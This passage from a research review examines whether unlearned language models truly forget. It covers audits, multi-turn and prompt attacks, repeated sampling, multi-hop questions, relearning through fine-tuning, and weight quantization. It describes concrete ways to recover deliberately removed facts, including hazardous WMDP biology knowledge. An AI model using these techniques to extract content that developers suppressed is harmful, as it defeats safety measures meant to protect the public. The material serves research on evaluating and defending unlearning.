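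The automatic grader appears to have sometimes scored answers too high. A person checked ten answers and found the grader's verdict right for seven. In one of the errors, the SimNPO model's output gave an author's parents' occupations as architect (father) and journalist (mother). The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the grader gave the invented answer 0.739. Such errors matter especially for fabrication methods, because these methods train a model to produce well-formed false answers.

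Gupta and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.924 between the grades and word overlap with the true answer. But false answers in the right sentence pattern also score well on word overlap, so the correlation doesn't rule out that the grader gave such answers good grades too.

The audit shows that a model trained with AltPO can reveal the truth. All three AltPO answers in the audit were correct. One gave an author's sex, which is easy to guess, but another named the Prix Goncourt as his award, and the third repeated the reference answer about an author's themes word for word. How often this happens is uncertain. Running the same questions and grader on a retrained reference model, which never learned the facts, would show how many "leaks" it produces.

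The high forget quality scores are also weak evidence, because the underlying test uses only 40 questions and can easily miss a real difference from the retrained reference model.

The audited example from the multiple-choice family asked the model to summarise possible answers but offered no options, so it didn't test whether the model would choose the truth once its trained falsehood was unavailable. The family's low leak rates therefore don't necessarily contradict the earlier argument that offering options exposes a hidden answer.

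Different methods also left different facts exposed. Across 320 matched pairs of question and family, the correlation between the grades for AltPO and NPO was 0.04, and the highest correlation between any two methods was 0.29. A developer therefore can't find the weak points of one method by testing another.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the plain questions into seven languages and counted the answers whose overlap with the true answer passed a threshold. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (3%) did. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the true answers were in English, an overlap score would miss a correct answer written in Arabic or Japanese, so the measure may partly explain these low rates.

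### Conversations and altered prompts

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether forgotten content returns when users do ordinary things like correct the model, ask it to think again or change the subject. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, and measured accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. They did not test any fabrication method.

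In one experiment, each model answered questions over several turns of conversation and was told whether it was right, then answered a single test question. For Llama unlearned with NPO and a retain term, a conversation about sociology raised accuracy on the biology test questions from 25.8% to 33.4%. For Zephyr unlearned the same way, a conversation of multiple-choice biology questions raised it from 25.0% to 35.0%, recovering 27% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. With RMU, accuracy hardly changed after conversations about sociology and fell slightly after conversations about biology.

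Unlearning had badly damaged the NPO models, so much of the gain may have come from the conversation helping them deal with multiple-choice questions, rather than from recovering forgotten biology. The same sociology conversation that helped Llama with biology also raised its general knowledge score from 28.4% to 36.9%. The Zephyr result is better evidence of recovery, because biology questions helped Zephyr more with biology than with general knowledge.

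The Llama model unlearned with RMU resisted questions about the forgotten subject partly because the subject stopped it from working properly. Once a conversation had touched on biology, the model's general knowledge score fell from 55% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

Asking a model to correct itself had much larger effects. In one version, Pan and Wang asked it to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right. In another, they told it when its answer was wrong and prevented it from choosing the same option again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama.

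| Method | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong answers corrected when the first choice is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Blind guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 |

Asking the model to reconsider restored about half of the accuracy that NPO had removed, even though the request contains no information about the answer. This didn't work on every model, and Zephyr unlearned with NPO and no retain term stayed at 25% accuracy.

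The results in the last column may arise because three unlearned models each chose the same letter almost every time in the first round. That would explain why they had exactly the same first-round accuracy, 24.90%, despite being built from two different originals. Removing that letter would then expose how each model ranked the other options, and the ranking was evidently still good. The original model's 48.9% is lower because it had already answered the easier questions correctly.

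Fabrication methods should be vulnerable to the same attack, but these recovery rates can't be applied to them because a persistent preference for one letter is much cruder than an invented biography.

Stronger unlearning reduced recovery in these experiments, but the models also became less likely to change their answers at all. Pan and Wang therefore interpret the lower recovery as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

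Changing the text around a single question can have an equally large effect. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight unlearning methods across three model families, also on WMDP's biology questions. The changes included rewriting a question as a conversation or a poem, removing its technical terms, translating it, and adding irrelevant text. None of the eight methods is described as training on false answers.

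One change to the prompt, which left the question itself intact, raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the change recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Probes trained on the unlearned model's activations detected little trace of the answer with the ordinary prompt but detected it easily with the altered one. A poor probe result can therefore depend on the prompt.

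RMU stayed near its usual accuracy under all the changes and kept most of its general ability. Some other methods, including gradient difference, also resisted the changes, but they had lost general ability, which may explain why no forgotten content came back. RMU also did well in the conversations, but it had the highest leak rate of the four methods in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. Those tests used written answers about invented authors, while the other two used multiple-choice questions about biology, so RMU's robustness in one setting does not reliably predict its robustness in the other.

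### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure that takes k answers to a question and counts only the most revealing one:

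$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

S_j is a score from 0 to 1 for how much answer j reveals, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many such sets of answers. If an answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, then

$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model has learned to say that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin but still gives the true answer, Rantzau, a probability of 0.02. Greedy decoding never produces Rantzau, but ten randomly sampled answers have an 18% chance of including it, and 64 have a 73% chance. If Rantzau's probability is 0.30, ten answers have a 97% chance of including it.

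Taking one batch of k answers per question would give a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, such as 200, and calculate how often a random selection of k would contain a leak. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four leaks in 200 answers, for example, the estimate is 19% for ten answers and 79% for 64.

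They applied the measure to suppression and representation methods, but no fabrication method, on three benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP and a collection of news articles. In almost every setting, leakage rose sharply as k increased, partly because the start of an answer often determines the rest. Greedy decoding may always avoid the first token of the true answer, but once random sampling produces that token, the model completes the answer with high confidence.

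One news question asked which new bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland. Under greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO wrote an unrelated fragment. The most revealing of its 64 randomly sampled answers contained the correct number, 669, but so did the most revealing answer from the reference model, which was retrained without the article. A number close to 666 is a natural guess, and one of 64 guesses will often be right. Leak@k therefore can't count as evidence of surviving knowledge until it is compared with the reference model's value.

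A high value also doesn't mean that an attacker learns the fact. The measure uses the true answer to find the most revealing reply, while the attacker has only a list of replies. In the Berlin example, if the model gives Berlin a probability of 0.50, Berlin would appear about 32 times among 64 answers and Rantzau once or twice, alongside other equally rare towns. If Rantzau had a probability of 0.30, it would appear about 19 times, and an attacker who knew that the model had learned a false birthplace would have good reason to suspect that Rantzau was the true one.

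As a remedy, Reisizadeh and colleagues repeatedly ask the model each forget-set question during unlearning and add the most revealing replies to the forget set. On TOFU, this reduced leakage to almost zero, even with 128 answers per question.

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with a fabrication method. They made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU, then tested it with plain questions, repeated sampling, and questions that a program adapted to the model's earlier replies. The table gives the percentage of 400 facts for which at least one answer counted as a leak.

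| Method | Type | Plain question | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | Adapted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | Fabrication | 1.50 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| NPO | Suppression | 4.75 | 7.25 | 14.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | Suppression | 2.00 | 18.50 | 34.50 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| Gradient difference | Suppression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
| RMU | Representation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
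| "I don't know", ordinary fine-tuning | Refusal | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| "I don't know", preference loss | Refusal | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 22.00 |

AltPO leaked less than NPO and SimNPO but more than the refusal methods and RMU. The relative gap between AltPO and the refusal methods is largest under repeated sampling, and some of it may be luck. A refusal-trained model mostly repeats its refusal, but a fabricating model can invent a new answer each time, so over 1,000 attempts some of its answers will be true by chance, particularly for facts with few plausible values.

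The results for adapted questions need similar caution. The program that wrote these questions had access to the true answers, so some questions may have revealed them. It also used up to 4,220 attempts per fact. Without the same test on a retrained reference, we can't tell how much of AltPO's 30% is surviving knowledge.

That 30% is also far below the 75% that Gupta and colleagues found for AltPO on the same benchmark. The studies differed in model size, forget set size and grader. Both found leaks that ordinary questions miss, but neither rate is a reliable estimate for fabrication methods in general.

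### Approaching a fact through related ones

A question can also reach a forgotten fact indirectly. Answering a one-hop question, such as "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?", requires one link, from Wattenbach to Rantzau. A two-hop question, such as "In which region was Wattenbach's birthplace?", also requires the link from Rantzau to Holstein.

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built such questions from what a model knew before unlearning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about a person, broke its replies into single facts, then asked about the people and things in those facts to build a network of linked facts. For the novelist Stephen King, a one-hop question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and a two-hop question is "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"

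The study tested 12 versions of unlearning on people from the RWKU benchmark. One version used an instruction in the prompt, and the others changed the model itself through further training or arithmetic on its weights. The preference-based method trained the model to say "I don't know", so the comparison includes no method that makes the model fabricate answers.

| Correct answers (%) | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
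|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average after unlearning | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Share of original accuracy | 20 | 28 | 40 |

Accuracy fell on longer questions for the original model but rose for the unlearned models. The same pattern appeared on TOFU and with two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-hop question with an alias raised accuracy by another 2.4 points. Differences between unlearning methods were larger than any of these effects. Subtracting the weight changes that come from learning the forget set left 54% accuracy on three-hop questions, compared with 28% for the method that forgot most.

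Shah and colleagues suggest that longer questions use different computation paths from direct ones. They converted the original model's activations into words to see where it identified each person or thing. For one-hop questions, it did so mostly in the middle layers. For two-hop questions, it identified the first item, *The Shining*, in layers 1 to 11 and the second, Stephen King, in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the path that direct questions use, the path for indirect questions could still work.

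They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The activations show where the original model finds an answer, but not which paths unlearning damages. One of their results also fits the hypothesis poorly. When they had the models work through two-hop questions step by step, average accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%. Once a model has written down *The Shining*, the remaining step is close to a direct question, so if the hypothesis is right, accuracy should be nearer the one-hop figure of 20.1%. Disabling particular layers in an unlearned model would be a more direct test.

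A questioner can recover a forgotten fact indirectly, without the model stating it, by inferring it from related facts the model still gives. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still says that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, a reader can infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

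They selected 200 facts from a public database that each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had learned. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts up to three links away from the forgotten one and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the forgotten one. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average proportional fall in this rating, where 1 means no support remains and 0 means no change.

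In most settings, counting related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the method had barely worked before the related facts were counted. One score, for example, fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. The drops are more informative in settings with substantial unlearning, such as two for Qwen, where one method's score fell from 0.715 to 0.516 and another's from 0.702 to 0.534.

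Methods that left most nearby facts intact usually left the supporting facts intact as well, which made the forgotten content easier to infer. Gradient ascent on Llama reached an effectiveness of 0.62 even when related facts were counted, but the model then gave its original answers to only 26% of questions about nearby facts it should have kept.

Whether such inferences count as failed unlearning depends on the goal. A model retrained without the forgotten fact could still have learned the related ones, so an unlearned model that closely matched it would allow the same inference. That would not satisfy someone who wants a private fact to be undiscoverable. Some inferences are also closer to guesses. In one case, the judge concluded that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto, because the firm was known for its link to the property company that owned it. This makes the conclusion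 plausible but doesn't establish it.

The method in this study closest to fabrication trained the model on random tokens in place of correct answers. Random tokens aren't plausible alternatives, and the method often had little effect, so the results can't show how a model trained on a fabricated biography would answer. Such a model might respond to an indirect question with a consequence of the falsehood instead of the truth. If asked which region Wattenbach's birthplace was in, it might rely on the false birthplace, Berlin, and answer Brandenburg, or it might bypass the falsehood and correctly answer Holstein. Testing the same model with both direct and indirect questions would show which happens more often.

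## Recovering forgotten content by changing the weights

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train the model further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights they keep private. *Relearning* is further training that brings back forgotten content. If the new data contain the answer, relearning is weak evidence that the fact was still in the weights, because a model trained on "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau" may have learned it again. But suppose the new data give only other people's birthplaces, and the model then says that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. If Rantzau can't be guessed from the new data, the fact must have come from the weights the model had before the further training. As with other attacks, the best check is to give the retrained reference the same further training.

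### Training on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this argument into a test. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, perfect unlearning of the year should leave the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

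$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
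2. They divide the facts at random into five parts of 157 each and make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They train the unlearned model on four of the parts.
4. They test it on the part they left out.

Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing only one format. The facts were dates of 20th-century events, general knowledge, hazardous knowledge from WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and birth years of invented people. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three kinds in *pretraining*, its original training on a huge collection of text. Deeb and Roger added the birth years by fine-tuning.

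They compared gradient difference and RMU with a simple fabrication method, which they call random incorrect answer (RIA). RIA writes a false sentence for every wrong option and fine-tunes the model on all of them. To make a model forget Wattenbach's birthplace, it might train on three sentences that place his birth in Berlin, Vienna and Kiel. The loss contains no penalty on Rantzau. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, then calculated

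$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

| Method | Type | Facts from pretraining | Invented birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Suppression | 88% or more | Below 35% |
| RMU | Representation | 88% or more | High |
| RIA | Fabrication | 88% or more | Below 35% |

Most of the knowledge from pretraining came back after all three methods, including RIA, which trains on false answers. However, the recovery rates compare total accuracies instead of the accuracy that unlearning removed. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of about 31%, and a method that changes nothing has a rate of 100%. RIA lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, so its high rate partly reflects knowledge that it had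 never hidden. The result shows that training on false answers did not remove the facts, but it does not show that RIA hid them less securely than gradient difference or RMU.

The birth years gave a different result. When Deeb and Roger applied the attack to a model that had never learned them, accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 35%, which is only slightly higher. Gradient difference and RIA therefore seem to have removed most of the birth years or hidden them from this attack. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts are easier to remove when learned by fine-tuning, because it stores them more superficially than pretraining does. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning, so tests on TOFU, including those of AltPO, may make a method look more robust than it would be on real people.

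This finding comes from one dataset, and a small flaw in an earlier version of it produced the opposite result. Some invented names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack recovered the information after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and RIA disappeared.

They also tested whether the attack can recover fine-tuned facts that are hidden but still in the weights. They taught a model the birth years by changing only the lower half of its layers, then applied gradient difference to only the upper half, so the facts had to remain in the lower half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. It is therefore unlikely that recovery was low in the main experiment because the attack generally can't recover fine-tuned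 facts.

Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten dates that the model had learned in pretraining, even after applying RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. After they tried a wider range of training settings, their attack also succeeded against RepNoise, a method that other researchers had designed to withstand fine-tuning. A failed attack would not prove that the facts were gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not uncover the rest.

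### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues described *benign relearning* in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a few months before Deeb and Roger's work. They call it benign because the new training data are harmless and don't contain the answers. In one experiment, they tested a fabrication method. They trained Llama 2 7B on the text of the Harry Potter novels, quiz questions and fan discussions, then made it unlearn this material with Eldan and Russinovich's substitute labels. For the attack, they trained the model on excerpts from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger".

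When researchers asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", and after the attack it answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, the attack recovered the missing name in more than 70% of tests, but further unlearning made the name harder to recover. Researchers could not compare the results with a model retrained without Harry Potter, because Llama 2's pretraining data already included it. Still, a full name is hard to guess from sentences that never mention it, so the model had most likely retained the name while answering with a substitute.

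Hu and colleagues found similar effects after suppression. They had a model memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, then used gradient ascent to make it forget the excerpt. After training on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, the model reproduced some passages word for word. For WMDP, they trained on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles, after checking that these didn't answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the original Zephyr 7B scored 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO had lowered this to between 1.00 and 1.67, and this training raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. Some of that rise may come from restored fluency, because the unlearned model's answers had been close to gibberish.

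A smaller experiment suggests how a name can return without appearing in the new data. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", made it forget the lists, and then trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". As the model became more likely to write "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark" next. Unlearning had made each name less probable but had left the link between them. Recovery was reliable only when the original lists repeated the pair often. The longest attack recovered the pair every time with seven repetitions, 23% of the time with three, and never with one.

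They then varied the text used in the attack:

| New training text | Forgotten pair recovered |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

They concluded that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten text. But the related texts in this table are also more similar in form to the forgotten lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared subject from that of a shared form.

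### Shared topic or shared sentence form?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published in February 2026. They began with BLUR, a benchmark that had seemed to show that closer topics cause more recovery. Its datasets differed in size, so models received more training on some than on others, and it measured recovery at a fixed point even though recovery rises and falls during training. When they gave every dataset the same amount of training and compared the highest scores, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much forgotten Harry Potter content as text about Harry himself.

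To measure likeness of form, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here d is the smallest number of edits and |s| is the length of a sentence. "He was born in Rantzau" and "He was born in Hamburg" have 22 characters each and differ by six edits, so their similarity is 0.73.

In the main experiment, a model unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors. The test was to give an author's full name from a description, usually their birthplace and date of birth. One dataset for the attack contained other questions about the same authors and had an average similarity to the test of 0.23. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors and had a similarity of 0.45.

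The same-topic data recovered none of the names at any of the four points that Yoon and colleagues report. The same-form data recovered 20% at the first point and 70% to 80% later. The test had at most ten names, so 80% is about eight. Neither dataset restored any names in the retrained reference, so the names that came back must have survived unlearning. The same-form data also caused more recovery than the same-topic data after all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, another suppression method) and in a second model, Phi-1.5.

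They explain the difference by noting that unlearning lowered the probability of TOFU's repeated phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the probability of the names. This fits their finding that an unlearned model usually supplied the forgotten name when given the rest of the sentence. Training on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the forgotten name then follows it, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

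The comparison between topic and form is confounded by the order of names and details in the training data. The same-topic data contained the forgotten names, but put them first, in sentences like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", while the test gives the details and asks for the name. Language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned in one direction, which would explain why these sentences didn't help. The same-form data shared the test's sentence structure and also trained the model to name a person from a description.

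Two further experiments have the same difficulty. In the first, a model had undergone gradient ascent on Harry Potter material. Training it on a text about the main characters had little effect, although the text answered five of the ten test questions. Training it on questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", brought its scores back to about the original level or higher, but this may partly have repaired its ability to answer quiz questions at all. In the second experiment, on WMDP, Yoon and colleagues took paragraphs about an enzyme from the forget set and replaced the words that answered the test questions with unrelated ones. Training on these paragraphs restored the forgotten content almost fully, and did so better than training on nonsense questions phrased like the test. Similarity to the forgotten text therefore mattered more than similarity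 to the test. However, the altered paragraphs still named the enzyme, and the test had only five questions.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that forgotten content returns when training on the new text has a stronger effect on answers that contain the knowledge than on answers that don't. This more general explanation would cover both topic and form, and it applies to gradient ascent and NPO but not to RMU. Yoon and colleagues measured something similar in the unlearned models, where the same-form data changed the weights in a direction closer to that of training on the forgotten answers. By this reasoning, a shared topic or form helps recovery only to the extent that it makes these weight changes overlap.

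The new data therefore need not mention the forgotten fact, its subject or even its topic. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, knowing one event's date did not help to infer another's, but all the questions had the same format. For some models, the data can be even less related to what was forgotten. Training on school mathematics restored most of the biology knowledge in the RMU copy of Llama 3 8B mentioned earlier.

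As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues vary the wording of the forget set before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too alike. This lowered the similarity between the forget questions and the same-form data from 0.45 to 0.22. After enough unlearning with gradient ascent, the same-form data no longer restored any names. The model also remembered more of what it was meant to keep, as its word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set rose from 0.10 to 0.41. Paraphrases by the much smaller Llama 3 8B worked almost as well.

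An attacker could also vary the wording of the new data, and the published tests of the remedy don't cover this. The remedy doesn't work for every kind of stored knowledge either. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs, where a fact consists only of a subject, a relation and an object, so there is no wording to vary.

### Which methods resist further training?

Fan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing twelve methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct with WMDP's biology questions. They trained the models further either on samples of the forget set (in-domain relearning) or on an unrelated task (out-of-domain fine-tuning). The unrelated tasks were solving mathematics problems, judging the sentiment of short texts, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In-domain relearning restored more of the forgotten knowledge.

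Suppression methods, which Fan and colleagues call divergence-driven, generally withstood in-domain relearning better than representation and refusal methods. The order could reverse under out-of-domain fine-tuning, where RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. Resistance to jailbreak prompts was more closely related to resistance to in-domain relearning than to resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning.

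Suppression methods may resist recovery partly because they damage the model. NPO left the model with 46% on a general knowledge test, compared with 60% after RMU, and in one example the NPO model answered a biology question by repeating a meaningless string. Such a model has to relearn how to answer before any retained knowledge can appear in its output. In-domain relearning also trains on the forget set, so without a retrained reference model it is unclear how much of the recovered knowledge was retained rather than learned again.

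RMU's advantage in out-of-domain training is also unreliable. In the independent researcher's test with school mathematics, the RMU copy regained about twice the share of its lost accuracy that the NPO copy did. Both comparisons used WMDP and closely related models, so the ranking probably depends on how strongly each method was applied and on the details of the further training.

Some methods include protection against later changes to the weights. One version of NPO, for example, searches for weights that can be changed slightly while the model still fails to answer. In tests by Fan and colleagues, most of these protections made models more resistant to both kinds of training, but adding adversarial training to RMU did not consistently help.

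Refusal methods did poorly against in-domain relearning. DPO toward a refusal was the most robust of them in out-of-domain fine-tuning, but this advantage was not consistent when models were trained on forget-set samples. Yoon and colleagues found a larger weakness on TOFU. Models trained to say "I don't know", by ordinary fine-tuning or by DPO, stopped giving the forgotten names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But after further training on other authors' names, the refusal-trained models recovered nearly all the forgotten names within a few steps, while the gradient ascent and NPO models recovered fewer.

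Refusal training may work better when combined with other methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines it with erasure and reports that relearning raised the average probability of the true answers on TOFU from 0.003 to 0.027. This ninefold increase was far larger than those caused by jailbreak prompts or translation, but the true answers remained improbable.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues tested a fabrication method. There is little direct evidence on how easily fabrication can be reversed, though one might expect it to be about as easy to reverse as refusal, since both teach a substitute answer. RIA failed to remove facts learned in pretraining, and after unlearning with *Who's Harry Potter*, training on text without Hermione's name brought the name back. On invented birth years, RIA resisted relearning as well as gradient difference and better than RMU. None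 of these experiments tested AltPO, so it is unclear how much its added pressure against the true answer helps prevent relearning.

### Rounding the weights

Forgotten content can also return without any further training. Developers often *quantize* a finished model, which means rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits of memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes 4-bit versions as the usual final step before release. In one common scheme, the largest weight in a row sets the size of the rounding step:

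$$s = \frac{\max_j |\theta_j|}{7}$$

If the largest weight is 0.70, the rounding step is 0.10. A weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.30. If unlearning had moved it to 0.34, it would still round to 0.30, so the rounded model would lose that change. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the changes that typical unlearning methods make and found that most are too small to survive 4-bit rounding.

The amount of content recovered varies widely. *Forgetting That Sticks* cites a 2025 finding of up to 83% recovery, but its own tests of gradient-based methods show gains of only 0.06 to 0.07. Fan and colleagues measured knowledge of the Harry Potter books after NPO on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 2.1 at full precision and at 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. On WMDP, 4-bit rounding made no difference to NPO. Rounding lowered RMU's score for the books from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the score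 for material the model should have kept from 59.6 to 25.8, so it evidently damaged the model rather than improving the forgetting.

Even if a method forgets well at full precision, the content can return when the weights are rounded. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods on TOFU with simulated 4-bit rounding. Gradient difference forgot best but was also the most fragile, with an 18.9-fold increase in forgotten content after rounding. That figure comes from a single run, and even a small increase can produce a large ratio when almost nothing remained at first. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed, so rounding had not simply made the model better or worse at everything.

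The retrained reference is a useful control here too. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) quantized a retrained reference model to 4 bits, and the changes in its four scores for memorised text and facts ranged from −5.9 to +2.8 points. One score for a model unlearned with the paper's proposed method rose by 9.4 points, more than any of the reference's scores did, but remained below the reference's score. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces a representation method, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

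The newest replication, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), appeared in September and again finds that forgotten knowledge can return after standard unlearning when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. To make this less likely, it proposes searching for weights that can change slightly without the model giving the forgotten answers again. This reduced recovery, and in several settings the rounded model scored better on forgetting than the full-precision one.

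These experiments concern suppression and representation methods more than fabrication, but the rounding argument should apply to fabrication too. Mekala and colleagues argued that a plausible falsehood requires smaller changes to the weights than a stock refusal does. If they are right, this supposed advantage could be a weakness, because rounding could erase the falsehood more easily and make Rantzau the model's most likely answer again. Asking a model trained with AltPO the same questions before and after 4-bit rounding would be enough to test this.

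## How the starting distance affects vulnerability

If Mekala and colleagues are right that a plausible falsehood requires only small changes to the weights, other things besides rounding could undo it. A small change makes the model say that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin, so a small change in the opposite direction might bring back the original answer, Rantzau. Unlearning would then be safer with a larger *starting distance*, which is how far the original model is from what unlearning trains it toward. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, and the same target can be near by one measure and far by another.

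### Three distances

*Output distance* measures how far the original model's answers are from the training target. For a single target answer ã to a question q, it is the initial loss, −log p(ã | q), which is large if the original model gives that answer a low probability. If the target is a distribution, such as equal probability for each of several towns, it is the KL divergence instead. A developer can calculate either before training.

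*Weight distance* runs from the original weights, θ₀, to the unlearned ones, θ_u:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

A developer knows this distance only after training. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the retain term as well as on the target.

*Reference distance* is the distance between the original model and the retrained reference. On TOFU, researchers can measure it by comparing the two models' answers. Comparing their weights is often uninformative, because training runs that start from different random weights can end with very different weights and still produce models that give similar answers.

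A model trained to say "Berlin" with probability 0.90 may have moved only a short distance from the original model. It may also be no closer than the original was to the retrained reference, which would probably spread its guesses over many towns.

### A nearby town and a distant refusal

Suppose the original model gives Rantzau a probability of 0.90, Berlin 0.02 and a refusal 0.0001. A developer trains one copy toward Berlin and another toward the refusal, and stops when the target has reached 0.90 and Rantzau has fallen to 0.05. With y for the true answer, the shift in log-odds between target and truth is

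$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\tilde a)}{P_{\text{after}}(y)} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\tilde a)}{P_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

| | Toward Berlin | Toward a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Log-odds against Rantzau, before | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| Log-odds against Rantzau, after | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Shift | 6.7 | 12.0 |

The shifts differ by 5.3, the same as the difference between the initial losses, because both copies finish with the same probabilities.

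The hypothesis follows from this only if a larger shift in log-odds requires a larger change in the weights, and a larger change is harder to reverse. The arithmetic supports neither assumption, and even suggests a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Undoing the training completely would take a shift of 6.7 in one copy and 12.0 in the other, but an attacker who wants the birthplace only has to make Rantzau the most likely answer again, which takes a shift of 2.9 in both.

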